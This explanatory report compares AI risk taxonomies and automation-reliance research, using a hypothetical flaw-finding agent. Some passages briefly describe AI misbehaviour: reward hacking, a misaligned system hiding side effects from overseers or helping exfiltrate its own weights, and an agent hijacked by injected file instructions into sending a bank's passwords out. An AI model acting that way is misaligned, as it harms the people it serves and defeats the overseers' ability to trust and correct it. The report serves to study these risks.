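# Malicious use, dual use and side effects as AI risks, and how they relate to the misuse of automation

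## What misuse, dual use and side effects mean

Researchers classify the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) partly by whether anyone intended them. Malicious use means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. A side effect is a harmful change that a system makes while doing its task but that the task did not require. An ability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. In writing on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious damage, "misuse" usually means malicious use. Researchers who study how people work with automatic machines have used the word since the 1990s to mean relying on a machine too much.

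A hypothetical tool can illustrate all of these. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that looks for flaws in software. The agent reads a program's code, tries attacks on a running copy and writes a report. Five things then happen.

- A criminal rents the tool, points it at a hospital's booking system and breaks in through a flaw that it finds.
- A small firm runs it on a new payment program, gets a clean report, skips its usual checks and ships the program with a serious hole in it.
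- A bank orders a test of its own network, and during the test the agent takes a server offline.
- A manager dismisses the company's human code reviewers because the tool exists.
- Engineers who have chased dozens of false alarms stop reading the reports, including the one that describes a real flaw.

Tools of this kind exist. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, used one of the company's older models and a fairly simple prompt to find flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

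### Models, weights, agents and safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. Programmers train it on many examples instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

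An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, adds that an agent pursues its goals with little or no human oversight. At the bank, a model that only commented on code could have given bad advice, but it could not have taken the server offline by itself.

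Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use. Some are built into the model's weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a burglary. Others operate around the model, on the owner's computers, where the owner filters inputs and outputs, has staff monitor for suspicious patterns, and bans offending accounts. The criminal who rents the flaw-finder has to get past both kinds.

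### The five events

The break-in is malicious use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defines the term loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, adds the condition that the user acts against the developer's wishes. If the company that built the flaw-finder used it to rob its own customers, only the 2018 definition would cover the theft. The wider definition seems better, since an owner who keeps all outsiders from using a system still has employees who could misuse it.

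*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts have seen organised hacking groups and cybercriminals adopt generative AI, including set-ups in which several agents work on one intrusion.

The bank's outage is a side effect, because the bank had ordered a penetration test but had not agreed to lose a server. A penetration test is an authorised imitation of a cyberattack that looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. The agent may well have run the same commands in the bank's network as in the hospital's, but the bank had agreed to the probing.

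*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains how this kind of harm arises with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over for even a tiny gain on the task, because the reward gives the vase no value. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list in advance everything else the robot should avoid damaging.

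Deciding what counts as a side effect takes some care. Amodei and colleagues consider comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. For the bank, this means asking whether the server would have stayed up without the test. If the robot were instead penalised for every difference between the room before and after the job, it would also resist changes that other people make or that happen on their own. The do-nothing baseline can mislead too, because a machine that suddenly does nothing while holding a heavy box is unsafe. Side effects also need preventing only if they are harmful.

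The firm that shipped the flawed program is an example of overreliance, which means trusting or following a machine more than its performance warrants. Overreliance can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It can also come from complacency, when people check an automated system too rarely and miss its failures. The firm's engineers may have taken the clean report as proof that the program had no flaws, or a long run of accurate reports may have gotten them out of the habit of checking.

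A false assurance from an automatic code analyser may be riskier than a false alarm, according to an experiment that used AI models in place of engineers. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven configurations of language models audit code together with an analyser's notes, and they falsified some of the notes. When a note wrongly stated that a safety check was present, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note wrongly stated that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, since a model could search the code and find the check. The models saw each function in isolation and no people took part, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how engineers behave.

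Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people ignore or switch off automation that would have helped them, often after false alarms. Even a decent tool can raise mostly false alarms, mainly because the flaws it looks for are rare. Suppose a program has 1,010 functions, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A tool that catches 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm on only 5% of the sound functions will produce 9 true alarms and 50 false ones, so about six in seven of its reports will be false.

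Some recent tools do far better. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. Outside security firms checked a large subset and confirmed 90.6% of the flaws they checked, so roughly one in ten was a false alarm. That accuracy helps engineers tired of false alarms, but not the firm with the clean report, which needed to know how many flaws such a tool misses.

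The manager's decision is abuse of automation, in which designers or managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who must run or supervise it. "Abuse" here does not imply a crime, and the manager may sincerely expect better software. The manager's fault is not having asked who will catch the tool's mistakes. Automation without a human reviewer is not always abuse. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026) describes a service whose reports require no human review, but project maintainers choose whether to join and can still read the reports skeptically.

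Suppose every firm in the industry dismisses its reviewers because customers will not pay for slower work. A manager who kept the reviewers would lose contracts and change little. This is structural risk, which means harm that comes from incentives and circumstances rather than from the fault of one person or system.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

An AI safety researcher who hears these stories would apply the word "misuse" to the criminal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a risk analysis from October 2026, treats misuse as something that can happen while a system follows instructions correctly, because the user supplies the harmful objective. An automation researcher would apply the word to the firm that trusted the clean report. That sense goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who discussed use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation together in 1997. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*,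 emphasize that people misuse automation inadvertently, relying on the machine inappropriately without noticing that they have violated an assumption on which it depends.

Both senses are still in use. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on how to test people who work with AI, uses "misuse" to mean overreliance, as do Liu and Gao.

The two senses of misuse differ in intention. A criminal means to do harm, whereas *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds wide agreement among researchers that overreliance is typically unintentional. They also differ in whether the machine works. The flaw-finder worked for the criminal but not for the firm, so a more accurate tool would have protected the firm while serving the criminal at least as well. Anyone who promises to "reduce misuse" by improving a product should therefore say which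 sense they mean.

Other writers use "misuse" even more broadly. Brundage and colleagues themselves mention "unintentional forms of AI misuse", such as biased algorithms. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) uses "misuse case" for both malicious and accidental misuse. It uses "abuse case" to mean the same thing, which conflicts with the use of "abuse" for something managers do. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) explains that the car safety standard ISO 21448 separates direct misuse, which can trigger dangerous behaviour in an automated driving system, from indirect misuse, which leaves the driver less able to control the car or makes an accident worse. Overreliance on the automation is an example of indirect misuse.

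From here on, this report uses "malicious use" to mean deliberate harm and "overreliance" to mean excessive trust in a machine. It uses "misuse" on its own only when discussing the word itself or how someone uses it.

### Dual use and access

Malicious use, overreliance, side effects, abuse of automation and disuse all describe things that happen, while dual use describes what a tool can do, whether or not anyone has done it yet. The flaw-finder had a dual-use capability before any customer used it. Brundage and colleagues give software that examines programs for vulnerabilities as an example, and Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, call AI assistants a double-edged sword in cybersecurity for the same reason. A defender has to find a hole before closing it, so the company could not remove the ability to find holes and still have a product.

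*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) shows that finding a software flaw may now take little skill. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, spent six hours using two free AI models and found a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. Otto reported the flaw, but a thief could have found it the same way and kept it secret.

Almost any general ability is dual-use, so the label is not very informative by itself. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI is dual-use in the way that human intelligence is. It is more useful to ask how much uplift a given system provides, meaning how much better a person does at a task with it than with the other tools available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes a person's ability with AI as a function of the person's own ability, the AI's ability, and whatever outside access the two have between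 them, such as a connection to the target's network. The formula is schematic and has no measured values, but it shows that one model can help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all. Otto's six hours are a striking demonstration, but they don't measure uplift, because nobody timed a similar novice working without AI.

The same reasoning applies to a developer's decision to release a system. The marginal risk of the release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If the criminal could have found the hospital's flaw with a free program, releasing the flaw-finder added little to the danger, even though the hospital's loss is just as real.

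Much also depends on how people get access to the tool. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its owner cannot recall it, and Bengio and colleagues note that its safeguards are easier to remove. A restricted system is available only through its owner's service, to approved users, or to the owner's staff. These restrictions range from a paid account that anyone may open to a short list of approved users. Access to Mythos Preview was tightly restricted at first. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, including more than 40 that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan and secure their own code and the open-source code they depend on.

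A short list of that kind would have kept the criminal out. It is less clear whether it would have helped the bank, which was an approved customer running an authorised test, or the firm that believed its clean report.

The invented tool therefore raises three questions. Are malicious use and side effects separate concerns when the same commands can produce either? Do they overlap with the problems that automation researchers call misuse, disuse and abuse? And how does restricting access to a dual-use system affect the people denied access and those granted it?

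## How AI risk taxonomies separate intended from unintended harm

Researchers have drawn up dozens of taxonomies that sort AI risks into kinds, and most refer to intention somewhere. They differ on whose intention matters and on where to put harm that somebody foresaw but did not want, so whether malicious use and side effects are separate concerns depends partly on which taxonomy is used.

### Accidents and attacks

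Amodei and colleagues, who described the vase-breaking robot, define an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". They sort accidents by where in the design process something went wrong.

Unintended harm may arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. This group includes side effects, where the objective leaves out things of value, such as a vase that a cleaning robot might knock over. It also includes reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. In other cases the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object on the floor. Finally, the objective may be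 right but the learning may go wrong, as when the robot experiments by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of these problems with real cases and looked for aspects that the scheme neglects.

Nobody in these examples means any harm. Amodei and colleagues leave security to other researchers, along with privacy, fairness and economics.

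Brundage and colleagues took up deliberate harm two years later. They consider only cases where a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises someone else's AI system, to undermine another party's security. Feeding false training data to a rival's system therefore counts as malicious use. They judge harm from the victim's point of view, so an attacker's belief in a good cause makes no difference.

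"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers unintended harm, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", by Brundage and colleagues, covers intended harm. Brundage and colleagues accept this division and describe AI safety as the field that deals with unintended harm. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. But the first paper's definition starts from what a designer wanted and the second's from what an attacker wanted, so a careless user has no obvious place in either. Brundage and colleagues also set aside some threats that involve no attacker, though they call them real and urgent. These include mass unemployment, races in which competitors cut corners on safety, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast.

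### Harm without a culprit

By 2019 the division into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this approach covers only the last step before the harm. Preventing what they call misuse would mean changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while preventing an accident would mean changing an engineer's patience, competence or caution. In both cases a change in one person's behaviour could make the harm much less likely, but it would do little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare a structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

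Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped turn defensive decisions into a world war. The trains worked as designed and nobody abused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden submarines and missiles easier to find, a frightened state might escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this scenario as an illustration and leave open whether it is plausible.

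Circumstances also affect AI systems. For example, commercial pressure led Uber's engineers to switch off a test car's emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on this work, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate category. For example, if pressure to publish helps spread a language model that a propagandist then uses, the risk is both structural and malicious. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

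Later taxonomies have a separate category for harms that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, such as job losses. Bengio and colleagues call these systemic risks and list them alongside malicious use and malfunctions. They warn that a risk may belong to several categories. Their discussion of manipulation, for instance, comes under malicious use but also covers companion apps that make users dependent, although nobody meant to harm them.

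The category of malfunctions is also mixed, since it includes both invented facts, which are plain failures, and loss of control, which would take a very capable system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids this by treating intent and competence as two of seven separate dimensions. With or without a malicious user, a system can fail at something people want or succeed at something they don't want.

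The term "systemic" can also be confusing. Bengio and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Chin lists cyber offence among the systemic risks in the code of practice for such models. A criminal's large cyberattack can therefore count as malicious use in the international report and as a systemic risk in European regulation.

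### Expecting harm and wanting it

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Of the risks they could classify, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, and intent was unspecified for the rest. These figures count the risks that authors have written about, so they do not show how often each kind of harm happens.

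In an earlier version of the database, which listed 1,612 risks, people cause harm intentionally in about 23% of entries and AI systems cause it unintentionally in about 21%, based on adding up the published percentages. These two standard categories therefore cover less than half of the listed risks. About 11% involve people who cause harm unintentionally, and about 8% involve AI systems that cause it intentionally. In the remaining entries, the cause or the intention is mixed or unclear. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to a human or an AI simplifies harms that arise from interactions between the two. They have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify new risks in the same way.

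Their definition of "intentional" is also unusual, because it covers any risk that is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. Suppose the company that sells the flaw-finder knows from its trials that scans crash some old servers, and sells the tool anyway. Under this definition the crashes are intentional, although most people would say the company expected them without wanting them.

A dispute over whether "accident" is the right word for such harm began on the forum LessWrong in January 2023. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) discusses existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Krueger objects that "accident" excuses the people who build a dangerous system, although they should have known better and some surely did. Krueger also objects that "misuse" suggests somebody set out to cause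 the disaster, although hardly anybody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, in which fairly selfish people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. On this view, most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

Several readers objected to Krueger's understanding of the word "accident". John Wentworth associates it with an obvious risk that nobody mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later first author of Google DeepMind's plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thinks "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but feared that talk of accidents makes it seem as if more careful developers would solve the whole problem, when incentives push developers to be less careful.

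Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between intended and unintended harm. He argued that newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume somebody would order it to, so writers need a way to say that the people who switched it on didn't want that. Krueger replied, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Byrnes answered that people can be to blame for an accident, as when a driver shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into an IKEA. A presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant likewise assigned plenty of responsibility to people there. But another reader reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it seems to excuse people.

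Byrnes eventually agreed that "accident" and "misuse" are a poor dichotomy, and gave an example that fits neither term. Two countries each order an AI system to win a war, and the systems together kill everyone. Byrnes still saw a "pretty solid" line between what designers specifically intend and what they never wanted. Krueger doubted that line too, because intentions are incomplete. The designers wanted victory, but it would be odd to say that they intended extinction.

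The objectors seem right about how engineers use "accident", but Krueger is right that two categories leave out the most likely kind of culprit. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a better scale from law. It runs from intent down through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to accident (a harm the person couldn't have been expected to foresee). Byrnes uses "accident" for everything below intent, while Krueger uses it only for the bottom of the scale. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the word, but they also disagree about how much of the danger comes from incentives.

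At least one taxonomy includes a category between intended and unintended harm. *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks by whose actions led to them and whether those actions were deliberate, and one of its types is "willful indifference".

### Sorting by remedy

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues instead define four areas of risk, grouping together risks that the same countermeasures can address.

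- In what they call misuse, a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The remedy is to keep such people away from dangerous capabilities, through trained refusals, monitoring, restricted access and protection of the model's weights.
- In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Developers can respond with better oversight during training, and then by treating the system like an employee whom they do not trust.
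- In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. Ordinary safety engineering applies, such as testing, gradual deployment and a "shield" that checks each action before it takes effect.
- Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. They often need new norms or institutions.

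Shah and colleagues say this is not a categorisation, since the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company, and they would then apply the countermeasures for both areas. This is sensible for planning safeguards, where overlap does little harm, but it would be a nuisance for someone counting incidents, who needs to assign each one to a single area.

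Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" focuses on misuse and misalignment and sets mistakes aside. It argues that defences built to withstand an adversary should also stop honest errors, and that safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. It allows for exceptions in military systems and in research that produces dangerous new technologies. The argument concerns harm to humanity as a whole, so a bank still has just as much reason to worry about mistakes that take its servers offline.

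A side effect may be either misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the system "knew" about the harm. In Shah and colleagues' technical sense, a system knows about a harm if the reason for it is intrinsic, meaning that the system could in principle predict the relevant factor from what it or its training process contains. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the factor, even if the model cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If a model jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told the model about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

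Under this rule, the bank outage would count as misalignment if the agent had read a log showing that the server fails under heavy load, and then sent the load anyway. The same commands would be a mistake if the log had been on a machine that the agent could not reach.

The distinction matters in practice because it affects whether an overseer can learn about a harm by asking the system. An overseer can ask a system to list the main side effects of its plan, and if the system hides them, Shah and colleagues expect the dishonesty to appear in its internal reasoning. But asking does not help if the system has designed a chemical compound whose destructive properties it had no way to foresee.

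But this idea of knowledge is so broad that it reclassifies the original example of the robot and the vase. A reward that ignores the vase is a faulty input to training, and a robot that sees the vase can predict that it will fall. Under the plan's wording, the breakage therefore has an intrinsic reason and counts as misalignment, even if the robot has no information that anyone values the vase. This puts the standard accident of 2016 in the same area as deliberate deception. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of knowing is very expansive. It is also hard to apply after the event, because a customer like the bank can rarely inspect a model's internal activity.

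A larger gap in the plan is that it does not cover developers who intend harm. Its definition of misuse leaves out the company that robs its own customers, and the other three areas do not cover that company either. Misalignment also requires harm against the developer's intent, mistakes involve consequences that the developer did not intend, and structural risks involve harm that nobody intends. The gap is understandable in a plan that a developer wrote for its own use, but a regulator who copied the scheme would have no category for a criminal developer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, distinguishes the builder's intentions from the user's. One of its examples is PoisonGPT, a model whose makers built it to spread misinformation.

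### Four hard cases

Four cases involving the flaw-finding tool can test all six schemes. In the first, the company knows that scans crash some old servers and sells the tool without a warning. In the second, a customer ignores the manual and runs it on a hospital's live network, hoping nothing will break, but something does. In the third, an outsider hides instructions in a file that the agent reads, and the agent sends the bank's passwords to the outsider. In the fourth, the company built the tool to steal its customers' secrets. The table applies each scheme's wording to these cases, though the schemes' authors might decide some of them differently.

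| Scheme | Foreseen side effect | Reckless user | Hijacked agent | Harmful developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Not an accident on a strict reading, since the company expected it | No clear place, since the fault lies in the use and not the design | Outside, as a security problem | Outside, since the system does what its designer wanted |
| Brundage and colleagues | Outside, since nobody aims to harm | Outside, since nobody aims to harm | Malicious use | Malicious use |
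| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | "Misuse", if recklessness counts as unethical use | "Misuse" | "Misuse" |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | Human, intentional | Human, intentional |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what the tool "knew"; neither, if accepting the crashes counts as intending them | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what the tool "knew" | "Misuse", if the outsider counts as a user | Outside all four areas |
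| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, though it surprised nobody at the company | Malfunction, if the tool itself failed | Malicious use | Malicious use |

The taxonomies agree most on hijacked agents, where someone clearly intends the harm. Even then, the label depends on the point of view. If an outsider hijacks a bank's agent, the bank sees a malfunction, even though the agent did exactly what the outsider wanted. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) classifies such attacks as intentional harm, including memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent has stored for later use.

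Taxonomies disagree on how to classify the company that foresaw the crashes and the customer who knowingly risked them. Both knew something about the danger, and neither wanted the harm to happen. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* counts users who unknowingly misuse a system, or take it outside its intended scope, as a source of unintentional harm. That description nearly fits the customer, but the customer had read the manual and so knew about the danger. Both cases are easy to place on the legal scale. Selling the tool is oblique intent if the company is sure that some servers will crash, and running it on the hospital's network is recklessness.

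### What the separation is good for

According to *TASRA*, a risk taxonomy is useful if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. A taxonomy can be complete without being useful. For example, one could sort all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

Separating intended from unintended harm is useful mainly because an adversary adapts. A criminal whose request is refused will rephrase it, while engineers who teach a robot to avoid vases have no opponent trying to get around the training. For this reason, Shah and colleagues give teams that test their safeguards against misuse extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* separates attacks from failures for a similar reason, since anticipating an attacker and controlling quality are different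 disciplines. Chin also lists different measures for each kind of harm. A company can counter intentional harm by checking who its customers are and disrupting malicious accounts, while unintentional harm calls for clearer accountability and for studying what caused past incidents.

The separation works less well when many parties are involved. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from different companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market's value within minutes. *TASRA* uses the crash to illustrate harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, and notes that several systems with different objectives may have no single "creator's intent" to consult. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible, also describes chains of causes in which misuse leads to misalignment, or industry-wide pressure makes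 individual failures worse.

Some safeguards work against both intended and unintended harm. Google DeepMind's plan, for example, uses monitoring and access controls against both hostile users and misaligned systems. Intention therefore seems a better guide to how rigorously to test a safeguard than to which safeguard to choose. A strict limit on what the flaw-finding agent may do to a live server would protect the bank from the agent's mistakes and from an outsider who had taken control of it. A background check on customers would have kept out the criminal but would not have protected the bank.

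## What automation researchers mean by misuse, and how far it overlaps

AI risk taxonomies mostly classify harms by who intended them. Research on automation instead starts with how much people rely on a machine and how much they should. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which reviewed studies from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine, and grouped what people do with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. All four categories are for cases where everyone involved wants the machine to do its job, so they don't cover sabotage.

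### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Use means that an operator chooses to switch automation on or off. Parasuraman and Riley cite two studies that found no relation between people's attitudes toward automation and their actual reliance on it. Trust matters more, together with self-confidence, and operators tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than their own skill. Lee and See describe a test of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city, who were sure of their own knowledge, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

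Workload and risk also affect the choice to use automation, though less predictably. Operators say they automate when they are busy, but experimenters who make a task harder often see no change in use. Deciding whether and how to engage an aid also takes effort, which can discourage people from using one that would have helped. These influences interact, and individuals differ so much that nobody can reliably predict what a particular operator will do.

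Misuse, meaning overreliance, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong suggestion. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an airliner's descent towards Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew typed part of a radio beacon's code and accepted the first match on the computer's list, which was a beacon behind them at Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain. Both crews were professionals, and Parasuraman and Riley warn that experts can misuse automation too.

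Disuse is the opposite failure, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers.

In abuse, designers and managers automate whatever the technology can handle and leave the operator the rest. Parasuraman and Riley argue that this shifts human error from the operator to the designer instead of removing it. Some aircraft, for example, have a sensor that detects weight on the wheels and blocks certain controls until the aircraft has landed. If the sensor fails, those controls can stay blocked on the runway, and the pilot has to deal with a mistake a designer made years earlier.

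Managers can make the same kind of mistake by setting a rule. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) describes a subway crash near Washington on January 6, 1996. A train failed to stop at its last station, ran about 470 feet into the yard beyond and struck an empty train, killing its own operator. Parasuraman and Riley discuss the case as abuse, because a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to the crash.

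Abuse also leads to the other two failures. An operator whose only remaining task is to watch a reliable machine has little reason to keep checking it, and so relies on it too much. If a designer sets an alarm to miss nothing, without considering how rare the danger is, operators get so many false alarms that they learn to ignore it. Both could happen at the company that dismissed its code reviewers because it had bought the flaw-finder. The remaining engineers, with no time to check anything, might accept every clean report and leave the long ones unread. More training would not help them much, because the problem is how the manager arranged the work. Parasuraman and Riley would have the manager first define the human job by what people can do and are responsible for, and keep the operator informed and in charge.

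### Trust that matches the machine

Lee and See (2004) explain overreliance and disuse through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the person's resulting behavior, and it does not always match their trust. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot fully but have no time to engage it.

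Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads to overreliance, and distrust leads to disuse. But calibration on average is not enough. If the flaw-finder catches 95% of memory errors and 45% of errors in the rules about who may see which files, an engineer who expects it to catch about 70% of everything is right on average but wrong about both kinds of flaw. In Lee and See's terms, this engineer's trust lacks functional specificity, because it attaches to the whole tool and not to its parts. Trust should also have temporal specificity, changing when the machine's ability changes, for instance after a bad update. And it should have good resolution, so that a large difference in ability produces a large difference in trust.

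People base their trust in a machine on its record (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). A new user who has a clear statement of the machine's purpose but no record of its performance may at first trust it almost on faith.

Trust and distrust also reinforce themselves. Operators who distrust a machine leave it off and so never see it work well, while those who trust it highly check it less, miss occasional faults and go on trusting it. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to run everything automatically and another to do everything by hand. Lee and See report that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system. A small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one, which operators learn to work around.

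They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". A simpler and less capable machine may therefore sometimes be the better product, because people can tell when to trust it.

Dzindolet and colleagues measured both overreliance and disuse. In one experiment, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw a computer's answer before giving their own. Their error rate was 27% when the computer was wrong and 13% when it was right, so they erred more by following it than by ignoring it. In related studies, students saw the computer's answer only after giving their own, then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own record or the computer's. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Overreliance and disuse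 seem to depend on the set-up at least as much as on the person.

Measuring overreliance in this way has a problem that persists in current work on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. By that standard, someone who sensibly follows an adviser that is right 99 times in 100 overrelies the one time it is wrong. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be the right policy even though it sometimes leads to a wrong result. It seems fairer to judge the policy than the single outcome, and to consider how hard it would have been to check. The firm that shipped the flawed payment program could have run its usual checks, but a patient given a wrong diagnosis by a chatbot at midnight may have had nothing to check it against.

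### Why people ignore good alarms

The flaw-finder raised mostly false alarms because serious flaws are rare, and the same can happen to a far better detector. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are dangerous. Let s be the chance that the alarm sounds when there is danger, and f the chance that it sounds when there is none. Real alarms then make up s·p of all cases and false alarms make up f·(1 − p), so

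P(danger given alarm) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in only 1% of safe cases will be right in about 1% of its alarms. In a million cases, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangers and give 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe cases, so 99 of its 10,098 alarms would be real.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even a detector that caught all 100 dangers would be wrong about 99% of the time it sounded. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10,000. A designer can lower that rate by making the alarm less sensitive, but then it misses more dangers. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this argument about collision-warning radar for drivers. Collisions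 are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings would be real, even with a sensitive system.

An operator who ignores such an alarm may be acting reasonably. In the example there are 102 alarms for every real one, so checking them all is worthwhile only if missing a real danger is worse than making 102 checks. It is far worse in an aircraft, but may not be for a photocopier. Parasuraman and Riley suggest alarms that show how likely the danger is, which operators may trust more than a bare warning.

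When the same detector gives no alarm, there is almost never any danger, since only one of those 989,902 cases is dangerous. An operator could learn from experience both to ignore the alarm and to relax completely without it, so one machine would produce both disuse and overreliance.

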